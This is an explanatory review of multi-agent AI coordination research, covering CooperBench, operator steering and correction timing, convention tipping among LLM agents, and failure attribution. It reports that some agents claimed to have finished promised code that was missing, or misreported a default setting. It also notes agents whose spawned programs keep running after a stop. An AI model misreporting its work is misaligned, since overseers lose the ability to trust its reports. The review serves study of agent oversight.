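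*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether coding agents could work together when they were free to talk. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but they tend to touch the same code. In 77% of tasks, even the researchers' own correct solutions for the two features conflict when merged. The researchers also wrote a joint solution for each set of features to confirm that one program could contain them all.

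The two agents worked at the same time on separate copies of the program, with up to 100 actions each. Neither could see the other's feature description or files, but either could send a message at any time, and the software placed it in the recipient's next prompt. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and ran the tests for both features. A task succeeded only if the merged program passed every test. For comparison, the researchers also assigned both features to a single agent.

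Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The loss appears slightly smaller in their detailed counts. A single GPT-5 agent solved 315 tasks and a pair solved 183, a drop of 42%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the numbers were 307 and 168, a drop of 45%. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

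On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if every added agent brings another feature that has to work. But if the features passed or failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so the added agents probably also interfered with each other's work.

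Sending messages made almost no difference to success. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. Messages did help the agents avoid editing the same lines. With plain merging alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. However, automatic conflict resolution helped the pairs without messages more, which closed this gap.

In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words, about a function that groups items in a list. One was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They agreed on exactly which lines each would edit, but not on whether the first option should be on or off by default. It should have been off, but the second agent, which added both options to avoid a merge conflict, reported it as on, and neither agent noticed the discrepancy. Khatua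 and colleagues say the agents coordinated where to edit but not what the code should do.

The instructions may have contributed to this. The prompt for every run included instructions to prevent merge conflicts and to divide files by exact line numbers, but none to agree on default values or other behavior. The agents were quite good at what they were instructed to do. Merge conflicts occurred in 29% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn, compared with 52% of the other runs.

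To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three classes:

| Class | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised, and sometimes reported that it had |
| Communication | 26% | Agents left questions unanswered or failed to share information the other needed |

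In an expectation failure, one agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where the function would go. The first agent then wrote its code as if the function would never arrive. In a commitment failure, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later marked the work as done, but the check was missing from the merged program. The partner had relied on the promise and could not verify it because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the code. In a communication failure, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer.

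These shares are rough because they come from human judgments about only 50 runs. Still, about three-quarters of the failures happened after the agents had exchanged the relevant plan or promise, so more messages of the same kind would probably not have prevented them. The successful pairs tended to make specific agreements that both agents confirmed, such as which agent would edit which lines.

### Later scores

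Newer models have replaced all five that Khatua and colleagues tested. In May 2026, the CooperBench project reported that a single GPT-5.5 agent solved 56% of tasks, while a pair that could fetch each other's code through a shared repository solved 51%. With a lead agent that merged both features, the score rose to 61–62%. The drop from one agent to a pair was much smaller than with the earlier models, but the GPT-5.5 pairs also had a better way to share code, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone.

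Sharing code also led some agents to copy each other's changes so thoroughly that both ended up with the same feature and lost the other one. Merging remained the main difficulty, and in 72% of the pairs' failures the final program was too broken for the tests to run.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a pair on 47 tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 for both. The single agent solved 26 and the pair solved 13, so this newer model lost as much from working in a pair as the models in the original study. The paper's own system, in which agents propose working rules that the software then enforces, solved 28. This suggests that working in a pair doesn't have to halve the number of tasks solved, though the difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that the system beats a single agent.

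| Model | Tasks | One agent | Two agents without a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 652 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 652 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 652 | 36% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 652 | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 55% | 28% |

Du and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark. They judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be unfair, usually because the tests required something that the task description did not mention. In one case, the description called an option "compress" and the tests called it "compression". Some failures in the original study therefore had nothing to do with cooperation. The faults affect single agents too, though, so they don't explain the gap. On the remaining 469 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66% alone and 59% as a pair. (The audit took place while Du and colleagues were testing their own system, which had passed only 21 of the tasks they removed, so its score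 of 79% on the remaining tasks needs some caution.)

### Agents that work for different people

The agents in CooperBench knew that they had a partner and that someone would merge their work. Mediratta and colleagues studied pairs of agents that act for different developers, and in the basic condition these agents did not know this. The researchers then tested whether making the agents aware of this, adding messages or giving other help made a difference.

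One pair of requests concerns a function in Ansible, a program for managing computers, that checks whether text is a valid name. One developer wants the function to reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True". The other wants it to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar", when a new option is on. A good, short joint solution splits the text at the dots, then applies the stricter rules to each part. Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on the requests separately. One rewrote the rules without the option, and the other added the option to the old rules. Each version passed its own tests, but no way of merging them passed both sets. When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, the result passed both sets.

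Improving each agent's individual work did not solve the problem. In one condition, the researchers let each agent run the tests for its own request and fix its mistakes. Both agents then produced code that passed their own tests on 98% of the conflicting tasks, but the merged code passed both sets of tests on only 38%. A single agent with both requests and the same tests succeeded on 98%.

The main results for Claude Opus 4.8 cover 50 pairs of conflicting tasks and 35 pairs that had to agree on an interface. Costs are in price-weighted tokens, relative to one agent that does both tasks:

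| Condition | Conflicting tasks: success | Cost | Shared interface: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents in turn | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Aware of each other, no messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Messages through a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
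| Messages through inboxes | 30% | 1.61 | 69% | 1.32 |
| Inboxes, agreeing on each change first | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Shared-file messages plus the partner's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

With so few tasks, small differences could easily be due to chance. The rise from 16% to 26% is only five more successes out of 50. Among the conditions with awareness or ordinary messages, only one did significantly better than no awareness on the conflicting tasks. In that condition, agents used inboxes and agreed on each change before making it.

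The researchers also ran three open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each in two harnesses, on all 155 pairs. The results were similar. On conflicting tasks, average success fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two unaware agents, and messages through a shared file raised it to 24%. On tasks with a shared interface, it fell from 72% to 53%, and messages raised it to 66%. Messages helped more when the agents only had to agree on an interface than when they had to redesign the same code together.

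### Was the channel the limit?

Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were limited more by how they used the channel than by the channel itself. Inboxes did not work significantly better than a shared file. When the researchers kept the shared file but gave each agent its partner's request and told the two to solve both problems together, success on conflicting tasks rose from 20% to 56%, close to the single agent's 62%. The shared file could evidently carry enough information for most of the tasks a single agent could solve.

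The agents also discussed the right things. According to Mediratta and colleagues, 88% of conversations about conflicting tasks dealt with the code that both agents needed to change, and 59% reached a concrete agreement on names, function inputs or who would make the edit. Khatua and colleagues, by contrast, often saw vague messages. The failures came after these discussions. Agents mostly checked for messages when they started and finished work, so many warnings arrived too late. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code. In others, they agreed on a sound design, but small differences in variable names or the order of lines made the merge fail.

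Delivering messages sooner would help agents that read them too late, but it probably wouldn't be enough. CooperBench put every message into the recipient's next prompt, and many of its pairs of agents still failed, though it used older models.

Agreeing on who would edit the disputed code may matter more. Once the agents had each other's requests, they named an owner for that code in 85% of conversations about conflicting tasks, and the share of runs with merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18%. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, against 29% for the rest. This doesn't prove that naming an owner caused the success, because agents may find it easier to choose one when the task is simpler. The agents were also told to solve the problems jointly when they got each other's requests, so the changes can't be attributed to the new information alone. In 15% of conversations, one agent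 did both tasks and the other withdrew.

Conversation was also expensive. On conflicting tasks, the pair that had both requests used 2.74 times as many price-weighted tokens as a single agent and succeeded slightly less often. Two agents working in turn did almost as well as that pair at 1.18 times the single agent's cost. Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost to 1.88 times the single agent's without improving the result.

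If someone knows in advance that two requests conflict, it takes less effort to give both to one agent or have two agents work in turn than to have them work in parallel. But developers who start their agents separately often don't know about the conflict, and working in turn is slower. With a hundred agents, the last would have to wait for the other ninety-nine. When two requests don't affect each other, it is better for agents to work in parallel without communicating, because they have nothing to reconcile and messages would only create extra work.

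## Changing the direction of a group that is already running

Suppose the owner of the online shop decides that every program must handle prices in cents. Agents A, B and C will carry on as before until that decision enters the text each of them processes. The *operator*, meaning the person or program in charge of the group, has to check that the decision reached each agent and that each agent then acted differently.

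### Ways to reach an agent

An edit to the starting prompt reaches all agents that start afterwards, but not those already running. In Carlini's compiler project, a short program ran each agent in an endless loop and read the prompt from a file at the start of every session, so each agent received an edit when its next session began. An operator can easily confirm that an agent received the edit because the prompt is part of the transcript.

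Whether agents will follow a new instruction is less certain. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested the instruction "do not ask unnecessary questions" on agents built on the Qwen model, in three runs of 200 scenarios each. Adding the instruction to the prompt increased the number of times an overseer had to step in from 67 to 80 in one run, from 65 to 66 in another, and from 72 to 82 in the third. Directly altering the model's internal computations cut the number to 9, 0 and 2, but customers of most AI companies don't have the access needed to do this. An operator who can only change the prompt can at least try a new instruction on a few agents before giving it to all of them.

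A *verifier* is a test or program that checks whether an agent's work is acceptable. The owner could add a test that gives the sales report an order stored as 1250 and fails unless the report shows $12.50. Agent B would learn of the change the next time it ran the tests, even if no message about cents had reached it. The operator can see in the verifier's log which agents have run the new test and whether their work passes. But a verifier can steer agents only towards things that a program can check. A test of the report would leave C's refunds unchecked, and a mistaken test would misdirect every agent that ran it.

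A note in the shared store doesn't reach an agent until the agent next reads it. A log of reads can confirm that the agent opened the file, but if the file is long, the agent may have overlooked the one line that changed. The operator can ask agents to put the version number of their instructions on each piece of work they save. Missing or old numbers then show which agents have fallen behind.

The operator can also message one agent. If the harness adds the message to the agent's next prompt, it arrives as soon as the current step ends, and the transcript shows when it arrived and what the agent did next. A program can easily send a thousand messages, but it is hard to know which agents need them. A message to B doesn't reach C, and the owner may not know that C reads the order file. Messaging every agent avoids this problem but distracts those that don't need the message.

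When an agent is too far off course for a message to help, the operator can restart it with a different task or move it to another group. (Some systems also let the operator edit an earlier message and continue from there.) The new prompt is certain to arrive, and the operator can check the list of running sessions to confirm that the old one has ended. But the agent loses anything it hadn't written down, and it may find the old plan again in the shared notes. Before restarting B, the owner would have to delete any note that prices are in dollars.

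A full stop needs no cooperation from the agents, because the harness simply stops calling the model. The operator can confirm it by checking that no session is making new requests, but should also look for programs that the agents started, which may still be running. If C has already sent a refund, stopping C will not bring the money back. In a system like Carlini's, the operator has to stop the loop as well as the session, or a new session will begin. (One of Carlini's agents managed this by accident when it shut down the program that was running its own loop.)

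### How long a correction takes to spread

Suppose 1,000 agents each work on two-hour tasks and read a shared instruction file between tasks. Their start times are evenly staggered, and the operator corrects the file at noon. Each time an agent reads the corrected file, it has a 90% chance of noticing the correction.

| Time | Agents still without the correction, on average |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1,000 |
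| 13:00 | 550 |
| 14:00 | 100 |
| 16:00 | 10 |
| 18:00 | 1 |

An agent that was about to finish its task at noon reads the new file almost at once, and one that had just started reads it at about 14:00. On average, agents follow the old instructions for another hour before their first chance to read the new ones. Agents that miss the correction work for another two hours before their next chance, which raises the overall average to about 1 hour 13 minutes. Together, the agents spend about 1,220 hours following instructions that the operator has withdrawn.

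More generally, if *N* agents read the file every *T* hours and notice a correction with probability *q*, then *N*(1 − *q*)^*k* of them still lack it after *kT* hours, where *k* is a whole number. The average agent works on the old instructions for *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q* hours.

Reading the file twice as often halves this delay. Raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.99 by making the correction more noticeable shortens the average delay by only 12 minutes, but it cuts the number of agents still uncorrected at 14:00 from 100 to 10. The average delay probably matters more if the agents' tasks are independent. If one outdated agent can damage everyone's work, the last few agents matter most, and they take a long time to reach. In the original example, the chance that every agent has the correction is only 37% by 18:00 and 90% by 20:00.

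These figures assume that an agent that misses the correction once is no more likely than any other to miss it again. But misses may have a lasting cause. If 100 agents have a harness that never loads the file, they will still lack the correction the next day. The operator can test for this by counting the uncorrected agents at 16:00. About 10 would fit the forecast, and about 100 would suggest that something is blocking the correction.

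### Steering by changing the tests

Carlini's project, which Anthropic described in February 2026, shows how much an operator can achieve by changing the verifier. Sixteen agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. They had no orchestrator and could not message one another. They claimed tasks by adding named files to the repository, much as the agents in the UT Austin example create folders. When an agent finished a task, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents relied on notes and progress files.

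Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and warns that the agents will solve the wrong problem unless the verifier is nearly perfect. Late in the project, for example, new features often broke old ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic checks on new changes, which applied to all 16 agents without anyone messaging them.

The tests also affected how the agents divided the work. A fast mode ran only a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples. If the samples were independent, 16 agents running 10% each would together cover about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

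While many separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Later, each worked on getting a different open-source program to compile. They could no longer divide the work this way when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because compiling it was in effect one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

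To split the work again, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, the test could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. If the agents' compiler had miscompiled one file among 1,000, halving the list each time would find it in about ten tries. Different agents could then find and fix different bugs at the same time. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those required a further search for pairs.

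The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors. If the agents ran without a break, their sessions lasted about 2.7 hours on average, so an edit to the starting prompt would have taken more than an hour to reach a typical agent. A new test could take effect the next time an agent ran the tests.

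Some problems remained after the tests improved. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one of them to merge the duplicates. Fixes kept breaking existing features. The agents also never made one part of the compiler's output small enough for Linux to start on one family of processors, so the finished compiler uses GCC for that step. Carlini attributes such failures mainly to the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. The project included no comparison with weaker tests, so it is unclear how much the tests contributed.

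### Redirecting thousands of agents

The largest published example of steering is the mathematics run in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents proved that, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether this was possible.

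On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and several other problems. Agents could communicate within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups looked for a proof that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others looked for a case where it breaks down.

Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved a problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to the related Navier–Stokes problem and put the Euler result in their prompts. It also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further when one became available during the run.

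OpenAI first encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them to other groups in new prompts. In the New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the researchers' role to a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

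| | All problems | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 4.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Output tokens | about 300 billion | about 130 billion |
| Output tokens per message | about 61,000 | about 48,000 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, suggests that the agents communicated little for the amount of work they did, though OpenAI does not give the length of the messages. If 10,000 agents sent all the Navier–Stokes messages over 88 hours, each sent an average of about three an hour. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

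Keeping the groups apart at first stopped one bad idea from misleading them all, as it would in any set of repeated attempts. Mathematics also suits this arrangement unusually well, because only one group had to succeed, nobody had to merge the work of the rest, and a computer could check the result. The shop has none of these advantages, since all three of its programs have to work together.

OpenAI does not say how many groups there were, how many agents it moved, how many reached dead ends or how many repeated one another's work. The published counts could be the same even if 9,000 of the 10,000 agents had duplicated the work of the other 1,000. About 170 billion output tokens went to other problems, and the Euler result is the only output OpenAI reports from them. OpenAI also doesn't say how quickly agents dropped their old approaches after receiving new prompts, or whether some ignored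 the prompts. The run shows that people can redirect a very large group and succeed, but not how efficient this is or whether the agents would have found the proof without being redirected.

### Steering a group through a few of its members

An operator who can't reach every agent might correct a few and hope that the rest follow. This works in some animal groups. For example, about 5% of the bees in a swarm are enough to guide it to a new nest. A simulation in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2005) showed that the followers don't need to know who the guides are.

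Each simulated animal keeps a minimum distance from the others. When none are too close, it moves towards its neighbours and turns to match their direction. A few informed animals also have a preferred direction. An informed animal tries to move along **d** + *ω***g**, where **d** is the direction its neighbours would lead it to take, **g** is its preferred direction, and *ω* sets how strongly it favours **g**. The larger the group, the smaller the share of informed animals needed to guide it accurately. When two sets of informed animals prefer very different directions, the group tends to follow the larger set, even if one set has six animals and the other has five in a group of 100.

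With 5 informed animals guiding a group of 50, a stronger pull from these guides (a higher *ω*) made the group's direction more accurate but also made the group more likely to split, which limits how hard they can pull.

The mechanism depends on constant contact, since each simulated animal adjusts to its neighbours five times a second. Without that contact, the informed animals would leave and the rest would carry on. Similarly, correcting 50 of 1,000 isolated software agents leaves the other 950 unchanged. If the agents use a shared store, others may copy what the corrected agents write, but only when they happen to read it.

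Language-model agents can also follow a minority when they interact often. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) drew random pairs of agents from a group and had both agents choose one of two names at the same time. Both gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had access to only its last few rounds. Once all the agents were using one name, the researchers added agents that always chose the other, and measured how many it took to switch the whole group to that name.

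Most models had a *strong* name, which groups tended to settle on, and a *weak* one. The numbers needed varied widely:

| Model | Group size | To overturn the strong name | To overturn the weak name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak name without any pressure, but it took a majority to convert Llama 2 agents from the strong name. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Indirect tipping* that a small minority may be enough to replace one convention with another, while changing back can take a majority. An operator therefore can't rely on any fixed percentage of agents being enough to change a group's convention.

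In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested groups in which each agent had only a few fixed partners. They simulated up to 100,000 agents by recording how four models respond to every possible recent history, then drawing choices from those records instead of calling the models each time. With four partners per agent, groups of one model took up to 12 times as long to agree as groups without this limit. With 16 partners, groups of that model took at most 1.8 times as long.

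Minorities could still convert the group, often with fewer members. When the researchers placed the minority at random, the share needed to overturn the strong convention fell from 29% to 13% for Phi-4 agents and from 17% to 12% for GPT-4o agents, but rose from 24% to 31% for Llama 3.1 agents. Having few partners also unexpectedly helped Llama 3.1 agents agree in one case. For one pair of words, they never agreed when anyone could meet anyone, but always did when each had four fixed partners.

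The minority's position in the network mattered more than the number of partners. In a network of 10,000 agents where a few had many more partners than the rest, converting the group typically took about 3% of the agents if they were the best connected, 16% if they were chosen at random, and 35% if they were the least connected. An operator with little time should therefore start with the agents whose work the most others read, which are also the agents an attacker would choose.

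However, an agent with few partners can still interact often. In the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, each agent averaged two interactions per round, and a run could last 100,000 rounds. For most models, Ashery and colleagues counted a minority as successful only if it converted the group within 30 rounds. If each round took as long as a two-hour task, 30 rounds would take 60 hours. Messaging every agent directly would be far quicker.

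The agents in these games also gained points for agreeing with their partners. A coding agent whose own tests pass has no such reason to adopt another agent's convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) adds that language-model agents behave inconsistently in social simulations, so applying exact thresholds to real projects is risky. A minority's weak influence is useful when the minority is wrong, because agents that seldom interact are less likely to spread one agent's mistake.

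### When to leave a group alone

Correcting a group too often can also do harm. *Neglect benevolence* is the idea that an operator may get better results by waiting a while between commands. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues studied it in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), where 21 people each directed 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 targets.

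When a person gave the robots a new direction, each robot misjudged it by a random amount. The robots then corrected their errors by averaging their direction with that of nearby robots every two seconds, but each new command brought the errors back. Every participant did the search three times: with no delay, with a 10-second delay each way, and with the same delay but with the robots' predicted positions on the screen.

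| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predicted positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With a delay, people waited to see what their commands did. They gave fewer commands, and the robots stayed closer together, as the higher connectivity scores show. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence. But people found the most targets with no delay, when they gave the most commands. The experiment shows that frequent commands make a swarm less cohesive, but it doesn't show that giving fewer commands improves the search.

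Agents that seldom interact have less reason to wait, because they are not averaging out their errors with one another. However, a second correction can reach some of them before the first has reached them all. Suppose the operator of the 1,000 agents replaces the noon correction with another at 13:00. At 14:00, about 450 agents will be following the first correction, 450 the second and 100 the original instructions. If the three versions call for different file formats, the mixture could do more damage than any one of them. Waiting until 16:00 would avoid most of the mixing, but nearly all the agents would spend hours following an instruction that the operator already knew was wrong.

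An operator may also send an unnecessary second correction. At 13:00, 550 of the 1,000 agents are still following the original instructions, which is normal but could easily look like failure. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* points out that supervising a swarm requires understanding its present state and being able to predict the effect of a command. The forecast of how many agents should have the correction by each hour could help in the same way as the predicted positions of the robots.

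There is also direct evidence from language-model agents. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, added a steering agent to a group of five agents that searched for answers to questions. Each of the five had a fixed role and handed its work to the next. The steering agent could see the overall goal and what passed between the agents, and it could add a note to a handoff or send the work back. Scores measure how closely the answers matched the correct ones, out of 100:

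| Steering | Average score | Steps taken by the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at about a quarter of steps | 41.4 | 13.5 |
| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at about a quarter of steps | 46.4 | 10.4 |
| Trained, at every handoff | 47.8 | 11.9 |

More steering made the results worse when the steering agent was untrained and slightly better when it was trained, so poor judgment seems to have done more harm than frequent intervention. To train the agent, Shen and colleagues took points from earlier runs, tried several interventions at each one, and compared the results with those of not intervening. An operator who can rerun part of a job could judge a correction the same way.

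When an untrained agent steered the group at every handoff, nearly all the harm was on questions that needed only one fact. The average score on these fell from 51.5 to 35.8, while the score on questions that combined several facts hardly changed, from 35.8 to 35.0. The untrained agent apparently did the most damage where the group was already doing well. Even the trained agent slightly lowered the score on single-fact questions, to 49.8, but it raised the score on multi-fact questions to 46.3. The steering agent used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a more capable one might need less training to avoid interfering when a group is doing well.

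## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

The owner of the online shop finds one morning that the sales report and the refunds are both a hundred times too high. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure like this. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, notes that failed runs often finish without an error message, so an investigator may have only a wrong result and a long trace.

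### Two definitions of the decisive step

Most methods look for a single *decisive step*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an action in a failed run a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have made the run succeed. The test keeps all earlier steps the same and lets the later ones adjust. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

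Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead attribute a failure to the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the group can still recover from it, so the blame falls on the step where that agent misses it.

The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose the shop's agents take turns, and a fourth agent checks each program before it goes live. At step 5, agent A starts saving prices in cents without telling anyone. At step 9, the checker approves the refund program without trying it on the live order file, and at step 10 the program goes live. Under the first definition, step 5 caused the failure, because the refunds would have been right if prices had stayed in dollars. Under the second, step 9 caused it, because that was the last chance to catch the error. The first answer suggests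 that A should announce format changes, and the second suggests that the checker should test programs on live data.

The second definition is hard to apply literally. A capable agent could repair almost any mistake until the last moment, so failure is rarely inevitable early on. Annotators have to judge which agent was supposed to catch the mistake, and they have little basis for that judgment if no agent had that job.

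### When there is no single culprit

Suppose agents A and B each write a faulty file, A first. Whether anyone can blame a single step depends on how the program uses the files:

| Files repaired | Program needs both files | Program needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Fails |
| A's only | Fails | Works |
| B's only | Fails | Works |
| Both | Works | Works |

If the program needs both files, correcting only one mistake doesn't prevent the failure, so neither mistake is decisive. However, Zhang and colleagues' definition adjusts later actions "to ensure correctness". If that includes repairing B's unrelated mistake, A is blamed only because it acted first. If one good file is enough, both mistakes are decisive, and choosing the earlier one is only a convention.

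The shop's error combines the two. If the owner catches it before the file holds any orders in cents, undoing A's change is enough. Repairing both B's report and C's refund program is also enough, but repairing only one leaves the other wrong. The smallest sufficient repairs are therefore {A} and {B, C}. Nothing in the trace makes either one the true cause, and the owner's choice depends on whether the shop should use cents.

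When several errors jointly cause a failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In one case, three agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. They answered "k" instead of a backtick. At step 8, one agent returned incomplete definitions from the web. The orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and a third agent used them to make up a solution at step 12. Correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped only partly, so the method attributed the failure to step 12.

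However, the method corrects steps one after another from the start of the run and credits each step with the improvement it adds, so the result depends on the order. Suppose a failed outcome scores 0 and a successful one scores 1. If the program needs both files, correcting A's file leaves the score at 0 and then correcting B's raises it to 1, so B gets all the blame. If one correct file is enough, correcting A's raises the score to 1, so A gets all the blame, although the two agents contributed equally in both cases.

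It may be better to let a diagnosis name more than one agent. The prompt in *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets a model name every agent that reasonably strong evidence points to, but not agents that only followed another agent's faulty instructions.

Experts disagree about blame too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three marked the same step in only 16.2% of cases, two did in 27.8%, and one expert marked a step alone in 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first may see a mistake in a step that another expert accepts. Shared guidance and a narrower question probably help. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators who had practised together looked for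 the earliest point where a repair could start, and all three chose the same point 74% of the time.

### The MAST taxonomy

An investigator can also ask what kind of failure occurred. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) to classify failures. They drew its categories from a close analysis of 150 traces. Human annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The full dataset has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks for building groups of agents. To label traces at this scale, the researchers used a language model, which had 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 against the experts, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026).

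MAST has 14 types of failure in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes briefly. The shares below come from the April 2025 version of the work by Cemri and colleagues, which covered just over 200 traces:

| Category | Share | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| System design, at first called specification | 42% | An agent departs from its task or role, or has no rule for when to stop |
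| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent ignores another's input or drifts away from the task |
| Verification | 21% | No agent checks the result properly |

A MAST label describes a whole run and doesn't identify the agent or step that caused the failure. The categories can also overlap. The shop's error could count as misalignment, because A didn't tell the others about the change, or as a verification failure, because no test used the live file.

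The shares may be quite different in groups that communicate little. The MAST traces came from agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). Three of the 14 failure types, including loss of the conversation history, assume a shared process and don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context. That paper also adds failures that MAST lacks, such as never discovering what another agent can do. *Ask Your Advisor* notes that several kinds of misalignment can happen only if agents exchange messages. A group that exchanges none could therefore have fewer recorded misalignment failures without being better coordinated.

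### Who&When, the first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues created a benchmark called Who&When to test whether language models could identify the agent and step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents that answered questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. An algorithm designed 126 of the groups, which contributed one failure each. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a group of five agents designed by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed.

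The researchers tried three methods with GPT-4o, a model from 2024: giving it the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. Giving it the whole log identified the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time. Going one step at a time identified the right step most often, but only 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of about 12% for random choice. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

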